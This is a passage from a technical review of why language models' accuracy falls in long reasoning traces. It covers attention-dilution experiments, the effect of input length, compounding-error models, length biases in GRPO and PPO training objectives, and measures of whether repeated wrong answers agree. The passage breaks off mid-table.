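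| Method | Average gain (points) | Tokens compared with normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verify only | +0.61 | 1.12 times |
| One replay | +0.90 | 1.14 times |
| Three replays | +1.65 | 1.36 times |

With three replays, accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. However, one combination, a 32-billion-parameter model on 62 coding problems, gained 9.2 points, while the other 23 gained about 1.3 points on average.

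Lei and colleagues attribute the 1.04-point advantage of three replays over verification to replay itself. But three replays also used many more tokens than verification. When token use was nearly equal, one replay beat verification by only 0.29 points.

The inserted text also did more than restore access, because it restated the question and the current answer and prompted the model to verify each conclusion. In the paper's worked example, the model calculated 128 − 16 − 4 + 1 as 105 near the end of a 3,326-token trace. After the replay, it redid the sum and got 109. The first calculation already used the right numbers, so the recheck corrected an arithmetic error.

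The paper calls weakening attention "a major cause" of the decline in long reasoning. The replay results are too small to support that, since three replays removed a net total of about 4% of the errors. They don't rule it out either, because the replays came only after the model had finished its first trace, too late to prevent mistakes in it. The paper also proves that replay raises peak accuracy, but the proof assumes that access to earlier steps fades to nothing with distance and that replay restores it at every step.

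A training experiment looks more favourable. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with replay scored between 25% and 29% on AIME 2025 from step 200 onwards, while one trained without it peaked at 27.9% and later dropped to 21.6%. The team ran each version only once, and the late instability may have had causes unrelated to attention.

### Lengthening the input

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested how input length affects accuracy. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with irrelevant essays in between. Accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could still find the facts. Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word from a 30,000-token input, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short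 inputs.

The researchers then replaced the essays with whitespace, and in one version masked the filler so the network could not attend to it. The table gives results for about 30,000 filler tokens.

| Filler | Distance from facts to question | Can the filler take attention? | Drops in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whitespace between facts and question | Grows | Yes | 48 for Llama on sums, 30 for Mistral-7B on word problems |
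| Masked filler between facts and question | Grows | No | 50 for Llama on sums, 34 for Mistral on sums |
| Whitespace before the facts | Fixed | Yes | Up to 20 for Llama, up to 17 for Mistral |

Masked filler receives no attention, so it cannot cause dilution. The only difference from the short prompt is that the facts and the question are further apart. Accuracy still fell by 8 to 50 points across the tasks, so in these two models distance reduced accuracy without any dilution. In the last row, accuracy fell even though the distance stayed fixed, so distance was not the only problem. On a coding test, Llama's accuracy fell by 50 points with masking and 19.4 points with whitespace, although dilution should have made the drop larger with whitespace.

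Length hurt larger models less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right at every length and usually lost only a few points on the other tasks, though Gemini improved on word problems. The largest models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test were also nearly perfect at turn 100 when given an error-free history.

These experiments lengthened the input rather than the model's own reasoning. A block of whitespace is very different from a trace in which each line builds on the last, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about drift in a trace.

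Du and colleagues also had the model recite the facts, then answer from a new prompt containing only the recitation. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on word problems from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without filler. This method removes the old text, as summarise-and-restart methods do, whereas Lei and colleagues' replay left it in place. That difference may partly explain why the gain was much larger here, though Mistral was also a weaker model solving easier problems.

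### Long inputs also shorten the reasoning

A long input can also lower accuracy by making the model reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put passages from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad mathematics problems. All five models tested wrote shorter traces and became less accurate.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
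| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The largest reduction in reasoning length was 74%, for Gemini on science questions that followed an unrelated earlier question. Its accuracy dropped by less than a point, so shorter reasoning isn't always worse.

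Most of the missing text was the checking that follows a first candidate answer. In one model's traces, the part before that answer was 12% shorter than usual, and the part after it was 36% shorter. To confirm that the irrelevant input caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and let the model rewrite them. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. Irrelevant text also made the model more confident in the same partial solutions.

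Less checking does not explain the whole loss. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples padded with irrelevant text. After this training, its traces stayed close to their normal length, but 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation in the prompt still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 89.8%, a slightly larger drop than before the training.

In another test, the team took traces written after the Shakespeare passages, added "Wait, let's check everything again" and let the model continue. Gemma reached 71.8% when they removed the passages and 68.3% when they left them in. For Qwen the figures were 69.3% and 68.5%. Because the traces were identical, the irrelevant text must have made the rechecks less effective, but it also made them shorter. The study doesn't explain what happens inside the network. Anyone testing the effect of length should record how much the model writes,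 because less checking can be mistaken for lost access to earlier steps.

### An error rate that climbs with each step

*The Deterministic Horizon* puts attention into the arithmetic of compounding errors. It studies tasks that require a model to keep track of an exact state, such as the order of a list after many swaps. Instead of a constant error rate, it assumes that the chance of an error at step d is

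e₀ + g × d

where e₀ is the starting rate and g is the increase per step. The paper derives this by supposing that attention becomes more spread out as the reasoning grows. The chance of a flawless chain of m steps is then at most

exp(−m e₀ − g m(m + 1)/2)

The m² term makes accuracy fall faster than it would under a constant rate. For GPT-4o, the paper uses a starting rate of 2% that increases by 0.1 percentage points per step.

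| Steps | Flawless chains, constant 2% | Flawless chains, rising rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 82% | 77% |
| 22 | 64% | 50% |
| 30 | 55% | 34% |
| 50 | 37% | 10% |

The "horizon", the number of steps at which accuracy reaches 50%, was between 19 and 31 for the main models. On the list puzzles, the rising rate fitted GPT-4o's results better than a constant rate did.

The link to attention is much weaker. The paper's central theorem gives an upper limit on how many states a network can track. It assumes that each attention head can use only about √L positions in a context of L tokens, which the paper presents as a convenient approximation. Even if that assumption is right, the limit is far too high to explain the failures. In the paper's example, the network has a capacity of about 11,275 bits, while tracking 16 items through 50 steps takes 2,212. The paper argues that each step must also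 pass 44 bits through attention, but that is only 0.4% of the capacity. An appendix reports that failures begin at about 3% of the theoretical limit.

According to the theorem's formula, shortening Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 to 8,000 tokens should reduce its capacity by about a third, but the horizon stayed at about 28. The paper concludes that a separate "effective" length governs the horizon and assumes that this length grows with the number and size of the attention heads. It tests that assumption on two small models and two large ones. The large models did better, but they also have more layers and parameters.

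Other evidence has similar problems:

- **Spread of attention.** In five open models, accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, with correlations from −0.68 to −0.74. Both change as a trace gets longer, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.
- **Difficulty.** Different models failed on the same puzzles, which the paper attributes to their shared architecture. Some puzzles may simply be harder. The list puzzles also require the model to find the right moves, so a deeper puzzle involves more search as well as more tracking. Tasks that give the steps in advance are a better test, and GPT-4o's horizon on one of them was 21.
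- **Fine-tuning.** Training on 5,000 correct solutions barely helped, which the paper takes as a sign of an architectural limit. It describes training only Llama-3.1-8B, yet its results list fine-tuned scores for all twelve models, including closed ones.
- **Classification of failures.** The paper's example of a tracking error starts from the list 1, 3, 4, 2, 5. The model swaps the second and third items and gets 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, which is correct. It chose an unhelpful move but tracked the list perfectly.

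GPT-5 successfully added up more than 2,000 numbers in Sinha and colleagues' tests, which also fits badly with the claim that no amount of scale or training can overcome the horizon. A rising error rate may describe the twelve models well, but self-conditioning also predicts that errors will become more frequent.

### Whether low attention causes the failure

All the attention measurements so far are open to the same objection. A model may attend less to an early step because it has changed its approach, or because later tokens already carry the information. The drop in attention would then accompany the failure without causing it.

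Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this by adding a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers believe help models carry context forward. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did not improve significantly, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama got worse, though in only two runs. A fourth model, OPT-1.3B, improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than controlling it.

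This is a useful warning but a weak test of dilution in long reasoning. The models had at most 3.2 billion parameters and no training in reasoning. The distances ranged from 5 to 100 tokens, and the researchers confirmed the change in attention only at 5 tokens. Most importantly, they boosted function words rather than the fact the model needed.

Dangal and Shakya also compared how well models recalled a name from earlier in the text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for the smaller Llama. They treat this as evidence against attention as a cause. But Llama's attention fell more steeply with distance, so the attention explanation predicts its worse recall.

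Xiang's experiments boosted the right tokens by adding a bonus to the prompt's attention scores. A bonus large enough to cancel dilution stopped or reversed the fading of the prompt's influence inside the network. A milder version made models follow their instructions more closely, but it also made their predictions slightly worse and led them to repeat the instructions. In longer conversations, a constant bonus worked as well as one that grew with length. Changing attention can therefore change behaviour, but the benefit seems to come from emphasising the instructions in general rather than from correcting for dilution. Neither study tried the method on a long calculation.

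### Changing attention alone

A causal test has to change only the model's attention, then check whether accuracy recovers. It needs an open-weight model and a set of steps that each depend on one earlier result. The model should usually get a step right when the earlier result is nearby and fail more often when a long stretch of correct text separates the result from the step.

At the step in question, the investigator adds a bonus b to the scores of the tokens that state the result. The text, its length and the positions of the tokens stay the same. A bonus of b multiplies the odds of those tokens' share, s/(1 − s), by e^b, so the bonus needed to restore the short-context share is

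b = ln(odds in the short context) − ln(odds in the long context)

The value of b is about 2.8 for the drop from 75% to 16% in the first table. It makes sense to apply the bonus only in the heads that attend to the result in the short version, because changing every head could disrupt other parts of the computation. The investigator also has to confirm that the share rose at the distance being tested.

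The important measure is the share of lost accuracy that the bonus restores. If the model gets the step right 95% of the time in the short version, 75% in the long version and 90% in the long version with the bonus, restoring attention has recovered three quarters of the loss. The same bonus on an unrelated earlier line should recover nothing. If it also improves accuracy, the benefit comes from disturbing the network generally.

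It is also worth running the test in reverse by subtracting b from the same scores in the short version, which should produce the errors seen in the long one. If it does, but adding b in the long version doesn't help, the model needs to attend to the result, but something else is causing the errors in the long version.

With a closed model, an investigator can only change the text. They can insert the same neutral passage either before an earlier result or between that result and the step that uses it. The two traces are equally long, but only the second puts the result farther from the step. Both versions need the same limit on further reasoning so that the model can't do more checking in one than in the other. A difference in accuracy would point to distance, while an equal drop in both would leave dilution and other effects of total length as possible causes.

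## Checking whether the training objective favours length

Compounding errors, self-conditioning and attention dilution can do more damage in a longer trace, so it matters why a model's traces are long. Reinforcement learning often lengthens them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses kept growing throughout training, which many researchers took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argued in March 2025 that part of the growth may come from the training objective, which divides by the length of each response.

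### What GRPO optimises

For each question, GRPO samples a group of G responses and gives each one a reward R, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of response i is its distance from the group's average reward, in standard deviations:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training then changes the model to increase this quantity, averaged over many questions:

J = (1/G) × Σ_i (1/|o_i|) × Σ_t min[ρ_it × A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i]

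- o_i is the text of response i, and |o_i| is its number of tokens.
- Σ_i adds over the responses in the group, and Σ_t adds over the tokens in one response.
- ρ_it is the updated model's probability for token t, divided by the probability the token had when the model wrote it. It starts at 1.
- The clip and the minimum, with a small constant ε, stop one round of updates from changing a token's probability too much.
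- Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model, often the one that training started from.

Training makes the tokens in a response more probable when its advantage A_i is positive and less probable when A_i is negative. The length normalisation factor 1/|o_i| gives each token a weight of A_i/|o_i|, ignoring the shared factor 1/G.

An example group has two correct responses, of 500 and 2,000 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each correct response and −1 for each wrong one. The table shows the weight on each token under GRPO and two alternatives.

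| Response | Advantage | GRPO | Token average | Dr. GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, 500 tokens | +1 | +0.002 | +0.00035 | +0.00006 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +1 | +0.0005 | +0.00035 | +0.00006 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.00035 | −0.00006 |
| Wrong, 8,000 tokens | −1 | −0.000125 | −0.00035 | −0.00006 |

GRPO gives tokens in the short correct response four times the weight of those in the long correct one, and tokens in the long wrong response an eighth of the penalty of those in the short wrong one. The long wrong response still becomes less probable, but more slowly. GRPO therefore doesn't reward length as such, although people often describe it as rewarding verbosity. Whether the average response grows or shrinks depends on which effect is stronger.

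The token average, which comes from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. Dr. GRPO, the fix Liu and colleagues propose, divides by a constant such as the token limit (8,000 in the table). Only comparisons within a column matter, because the overall scale depends on the chosen constant.

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025), if k of N responses are correct, a correct one has an advantage of √((N − k)/k) and a wrong one −√(k/(N − k)). With one correct response in eight, these are +2.65 and −0.38. Measured by the sum of the absolute values of all eight advantages, this question carries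 66% as much weight as one with four correct responses, compared with 44% without the division.

### What happens without the division

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Responses got longer in both runs as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining also wrote shorter responses when trained with Dr. GRPO.

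This is good evidence that the formula contributes to length, though the fix removes two divisions at once and the main comparison doesn't separate their effects. Responses also grew under Dr. GRPO, so something else lengthens them too. Some of that growth may be useful reasoning. However, the base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. These phrases became more common after training, but responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

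PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older algorithm that GRPO builds on, does not divide by response length in its objective. But Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source implementations they checked (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every context has the same length and the division is by a constant. Two of the five implementations belong to projects that had reproduced DeepSeek's growth in response length, so the bias may have affected those results as well.

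Research recipes from 2026 still differ in how they average the loss. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, mostly follow DAPO and average over tokens. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, divide by response length, as GRPO does. The algorithm's name may not identify the averaging method, so an investigator has to find the line of code that averages the loss.

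### The PPO result

PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from a partial response. Each new token changes the prediction by some amount δ, and the last δ also includes the actual reward. A token's advantage combines its own δ with later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_(t+1) + λ² δ_(t+2) + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a later surprise reaches. A common value is 0.95.

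Suppose the predictions barely change until the end, where the outcome differs from the last prediction by R. The last token gets an advantage of R, the one before it λR, the one before that λ²R, and so on. In a long response these add up to about R/(1 − λ). Averaging over T tokens and reversing the sign gives the loss:

average loss ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ))

With λ = 0.95, this is −20R/T. For a wrong answer with R = −1, the loss is 0.02 at 1,000 tokens and 0.0025 at 8,000. For a correct answer with R = +1, it is −0.04 at 500 tokens and −0.01 at 2,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO with λ below 1 favours long responses when they are wrong and short ones when they are right. With λ = 1, the main term is −R at any length, but errors in the value network's predictions add up over the whole response.

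The result depends on averaging the loss over T. If the code summed the loss instead, the main term would be about −20R at any length, so the result largely restates what Liu and colleagues found in the PPO code. The result also requires very steady predictions. If ε stands for the largest change in prediction from one token to the next, the possible error is about ε/(1 − λ), which does not shrink as the response grows. With R = 1 and 8,000 tokens, that error could exceed the main term unless ε is below 0.000125.

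To test the idea, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned the same reward of −0.5. The loss fell as the responses got longer. Fatemi and colleagues call this direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. But the formula gives longer responses a smaller loss whatever made them longer. Training also works by changing token probabilities, and cannot directly choose a length with a lower loss. It is more telling that the responses grew even though a longer one never earned a better reward.

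### Why wrong answers get longer

Fatemi and colleagues object to the usual account of GRPO because a longer response has a larger divisor but also more terms in the sum, so its total weight stays the same. This is correct, and the total for each response in the example is +1 or −1. But the weights on individual tokens still differ, and those weights, not the total, change the model's next choice of token.

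The paper proposes looking at the token that ends the response. Training on a wrong answer makes this token less probable, so the next attempt is more likely to continue past the same point. Training on a correct answer does the reverse. The pressure to continue after a wrong answer would remain under Dr. GRPO, because it requires only a negative advantage. Length normalisation makes this pressure uneven. In the example, stopping after 1,000 tokens with a wrong answer gets eight times the penalty of stopping after 8,000.

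The argument covers only the end token. The same update also lowers the probability of every earlier token that kept the response going, and some of the lost probability may shift to stopping sooner. So the theorem doesn't prove that the whole response will get longer.

Experiments suggest that learning from wrong answers lengthens responses. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, the model's wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer. The same happened with a simpler method that raised the probability of correct responses and lowered that of wrong ones. When the model learned only from its correct responses, its wrong answers stayed about the same length, but its accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 71.4% for GRPO.

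In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on harder mathematics, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They computed the advantages as usual, then dropped either the correct or the wrong responses before each update. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 under two limits on response length.

| Model and training | Limit of 32,768 tokens | Limit of 8,192 tokens | Loss (points) |
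| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, correct responses only | 34.0% | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| 1.5B, wrong responses only | 35.0% | 29.7% | 5.3 |
| 7B, correct responses only | 49.2% | 47.9% | 1.3 |
| 7B, wrong responses only | 54.9% | 51.0% | 3.9 |

The models trained on wrong responses lost more accuracy under the tighter limit, which suggests that they relied more on long traces. They were at least as accurate when they had room to finish, so any extra length from training on wrong answers does not seem to have done much harm here.

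### Growth and shrinkage from other causes

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, accept that GRPO has a length bias but consider it minor because correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to each update. The advantages in a group do always add up to zero, but the bias could still make correct answers shorter and wrong ones longer while the average length hardly changes. They did not train with a version of GRPO that leaves out the division by response length, so their claim is supported only by this argument.

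The bias is easier to see in GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole response, so clipping discards whole responses instead of single tokens. With the usual settings, it discards more wrong responses than correct ones. The update therefore comes mostly from correct responses, for which the objective favours brevity. In a controlled comparison on an image-and-text model, responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues removed the bias from GSPO by multiplying each response's loss by its length, and called the resulting method LUSPO.

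| Model | Method | Average length (tokens) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Removing length normalisation made responses longer here, the opposite of what happened with Dr. GRPO. So an investigator who finds length normalisation in the code can't assume it lengthened the traces.

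The training questions also affect response length. GSPO shortened the image-and-text model's responses on one dataset, but lengthened them when the researchers added harder mathematics problems. The reward can favour length directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Feng and colleagues scored a model's reasoning about sound recordings against a list of criteria. A longer trace can satisfy more criteria, so they added a penalty that grew with length. The length of the reasoning then stabilised.

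A stronger objection to the length-bias account comes from questions the model always gets right. If every response in a group is correct, every advantage is zero, and neither length normalisation nor the end-token effect can act on that question. Wu, Chen and colleagues tracked responses to a set of such questions during training without a KL penalty. The responses still got longer, on both training and test questions. They also got longer when the researchers trained the same base model by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate worked examples and doesn't use advantages.

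Words such as "however" and "wait" became more common on both easy and hard problems, but increased more on the hard ones. Wu, Chen and colleagues infer that the model learns to hesitate and recheck on hard problems, then does the same on easy ones because one network handles both. This seems likely, but the word counts do not establish it, because a length bias acting on the hard problems could spread to the easy ones in the same way. Repeating the experiment with Dr. GRPO would help distinguish the two explanations.

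Zero advantages are common. Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of problems in one set and 27.1% in the other received both right and wrong answers, and the advantage was zero for all the rest.

If the objective includes a KL penalty, only that penalty still changes the model on such problems. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on four problems it could not solve, its responses quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They think this happened because short responses incur a smaller KL penalty. PPO had lengthened the same model's responses when every answer was wrong.

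### Checking a training run

1. **Find the divisor.** Look for the line that averages the loss, and note whether it divides by the length of each response, by all the tokens in a group or batch, or by a constant. For PPO, record λ as well.
2. **Look for other terms that depend on length.** These include KL penalties, length bonuses, and token limits that make unfinished responses count as wrong.
3. **Plot length separately for different outcomes.** Follow correct answers, wrong answers and always-solved questions over the course of training. Growth mainly in wrong answers fits a length bias. Growth on always-solved questions points to a habit that has spread.
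4. **Change only the divisor.** Train again from the same starting model and keep the standard deviation, data and reward unchanged. Several runs of each version are necessary, because response length can also vary between runs.

Without the training code, it is hard to tell from a finished model's outputs whether the objective favoured length. Wrong answers are usually longer than correct ones, but hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers, so the difference would appear even with an unbiased objective.

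### One score for the whole trace

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, including those written after the model found the answer. In the example trace for 47 + 38 + 26, the model reached 111 at step 2 but ended on 101. Training would make the correct first two steps less probable, along with the dropped carry at step 4.

Giving every token the same score is a crude way to assign credit, but it doesn't by itself favour length. When the only reward comes at the end, every token leads to that same reward, and Liu and colleagues show mathematically that a single score for all tokens gives the right update on average. A harmless recheck appears in both right and wrong responses, so over many samples its credits and penalties should roughly cancel, leaving little pressure to remove it. Samineni and colleagues attribute longer responses to the uniform score, but their explanation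 also depends on the division by length.

*Know When to Stop* tries to give credit more precisely, with a method called DASH. A program searches the trace for places where the model commits to an answer, such as "the answer is 111", and compares each one with the known solution. These commitments divide the trace into segments:

- The text before the first commitment gets credit if the trace ends correctly. It gets a little credit if the trace found the right answer and then lost it, and neither credit nor penalty if it never found it.
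- A later segment that leads to a correct answer gets credit, which shrinks if the model keeps confirming the same answer.
- A later segment that leads to a wrong answer gets a penalty. In the main GRPO version, the penalty triples over the first two thirds of the segment and then stays level.

In the example, the working up to 111 would get a little credit, and everything from there to 101 would get a growing penalty. The method also gives a partial reward to a trace that reaches the right answer but later departs from it, and this reward is larger when the departure comes near the end.

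The main tests used a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, trained on 16,500 mathematics problems with 16 responses per group. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of these | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.7 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for brevity | 66.5 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 56.9 |
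| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

Adding DASH raised the average slightly, by 0.5 points over GRPO and 1.3 over Dr. GRPO. The largest single improvement, 4.1 points on Minerva Math, was measured with only one attempt per question. On AIME 2025, Dr. GRPO scored 2.8 points higher without DASH, even though DASH should help most there, since the paper reports that the model loses correct answers most often on that benchmark. DASH improved on GRPO by more in two other models, with gains of 1.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 4.1 for a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

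It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from scoring segments separately. Keeping the segments but removing the partial reward lowered average accuracy to 54.6%, below plain GRPO, while removing only the growing penalty lowered average accuracy to 55.3%.

Compared with Dr. GRPO, DASH reduced explicit changes of approach by 41% while average trace length stayed almost the same. A model can evidently reason badly even in a short trace. An earlier analysis of the untrained model found that, among the shortest fifth of its AIME traces, wrong ones recomputed values about three times as often per 100 words as correct ones.

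### Why longer does not have to mean worse

A training objective that favours length would explain why traces are long, but not why answers are wrong. If the extra length seriously reduced accuracy, shortening the traces should improve it, but the results of shortening are mixed.

Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to further train two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on only eight problems, each of which the models could sometimes solve. Average response length fell by 54% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 points on the three mathematics tests but rose by 12.5 and 7.4 points, respectively, on a multiple-choice science test. The training also penalised answers in the wrong format, so better formatting could explain part of that gain. Most of the deleted mathematics text was therefore unnecessary, but there is little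 sign that it caused errors.

Wu, Chen and colleagues got better results by targeting only extreme cases. When all 32 responses to a question are correct, their method cuts off any response whose length is more than three standard deviations above the group's average. The cut usually removes the final answer, so the response counts as wrong. With one wrong response and 31 correct ones, the wrong response gets an advantage of −5.57 and each correct one gets +0.18. This large penalty lets the method work even though it affects only about 0.5% of responses. The table shows AIME 2024 results for training with two token limits.

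| Model | Before training | Trained with a 4,000-token limit | Trained with an 8,000-token limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 43.1%, 3,342 tokens | 52.2%, 5,151 tokens |
| 7B | 55.1%, 13,088 tokens | 54.8%, 2,958 tokens | 62.6%, 4,903 tokens |
| 32B | 72.4%, 10,299 tokens | 65.3%, 2,622 tokens | 73.2%, 4,151 tokens |

Much of the higher accuracy must come from the additional training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO on the same problems reached 57.6% with 9,983 tokens, 5 points below the new method despite using twice as many tokens. The two training methods also differ in other ways, so shorter reasoning may not be the reason for the gap. The tighter limit lowered the largest model's accuracy by 7 points, so shortening can also remove necessary reasoning.

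Nohara and colleagues tested most directly how trained length relates to accuracy. They trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters many times, varying the kind and strength of the length penalty while keeping the rest of the set-up closely matched. In many cases, accuracy rose with average response length, then levelled off or fell. The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, which scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens but 19.5% when trained without a length penalty, with responses of more than 12,000 tokens. The fall was milder in Qwen3-1.7B, where the version without a penalty did as well as the best penalised version or slightly better. Accuracy also peaked and then fell in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to write code.

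Each point on these curves is a separately trained model. A length penalty changes which responses the model learns from, so it may also change how well the model reasons at a given length. The most common answer to each question kept getting more accurate at lengths where average accuracy had stopped rising, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer reasoning simply makes a model worse.

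How much extra length hurts accuracy depends on what happens in the added steps. In the recovery model described earlier, accuracy keeps falling as steps are added if the language model can never repair a mistake, but levels off if it has some chance of recovering at each step.

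## Using repeated samples to tell random errors from systematic ones

One wrong answer isn't enough to tell whether the model slipped or would make the same mistake every time, so it helps to run the question many times. Suppose a model attempts 47 + 38 + 26 thirty times and gets ten wrong totals. If they are all different, the model is probably making random slips, but if all ten are 101, it probably has trouble with one particular carry.

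A simple measure of agreement is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calls this the collision index. With n wrong answers, of which n_a give the particular answer a, it is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If seven of the ten wrong totals are 101, two are 110 and one is 113, C is (42 + 2 + 0)/90, or 49%. Free-form answers make a clearer test than multiple choice, because random picks among three wrong options match a third of the time. The prompt and sampling settings should stay the same in every run. Thirty runs give only a rough estimate of the error rate on one question. If half the answers are wrong, the 95% interval is about 18 percentage points either way.

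When all the wrong answers agree, a sensible first step is to check the answer key. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to 6 of the 198 GPQA questions. On one of these, all four reported 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in other units.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

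Statisticians split error into bias, which remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. For a multiple-choice question, write the correct answer as a list with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others, and write each attempt the same way. The error of an attempt is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Averaging the lists from all the attempts gives the model's average answer. Then

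error = bias² + variance

where bias² is the squared distance from the average answer to the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance from each attempt to the average answer. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The table compares three invented models on ten questions with four options each. All three are wrong 40% of the time.

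| Pattern of errors | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that two wrong answers match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right on six questions, always the same wrong option on the other four | 0.80 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong 40% of the time on every question, always with the same wrong option | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% | 100% |
| Wrong 40% of the time on every question, spread evenly over the wrong options | 0.21 | 0.59 | 73% | 33% |

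In the second row, the wrong answers to each question agree perfectly, yet error-incoherence is 60% because the model alternates between the right answer and the wrong one. Let e be the error rate on one question and c the chance that two wrong answers match. Two attempts then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e²c. The variance is one minus that, and the error is 2e, so

error-incoherence = 1 − e(1 + c)/2

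Error-incoherence therefore rises when wrong answers agree less or when the model is wrong less often. To find out whether the wrong answers agree, an investigator also needs to look at c.

### What each explanation predicts

Repeating one question keeps its difficulty fixed, which removes the selection effect. The remaining explanations make these predictions about wrong answers in separate runs:

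| Explanation | Wrong answers across runs |
| --- | --- |
| Compounding of chance errors | Scatter, because the slips happen at different steps |
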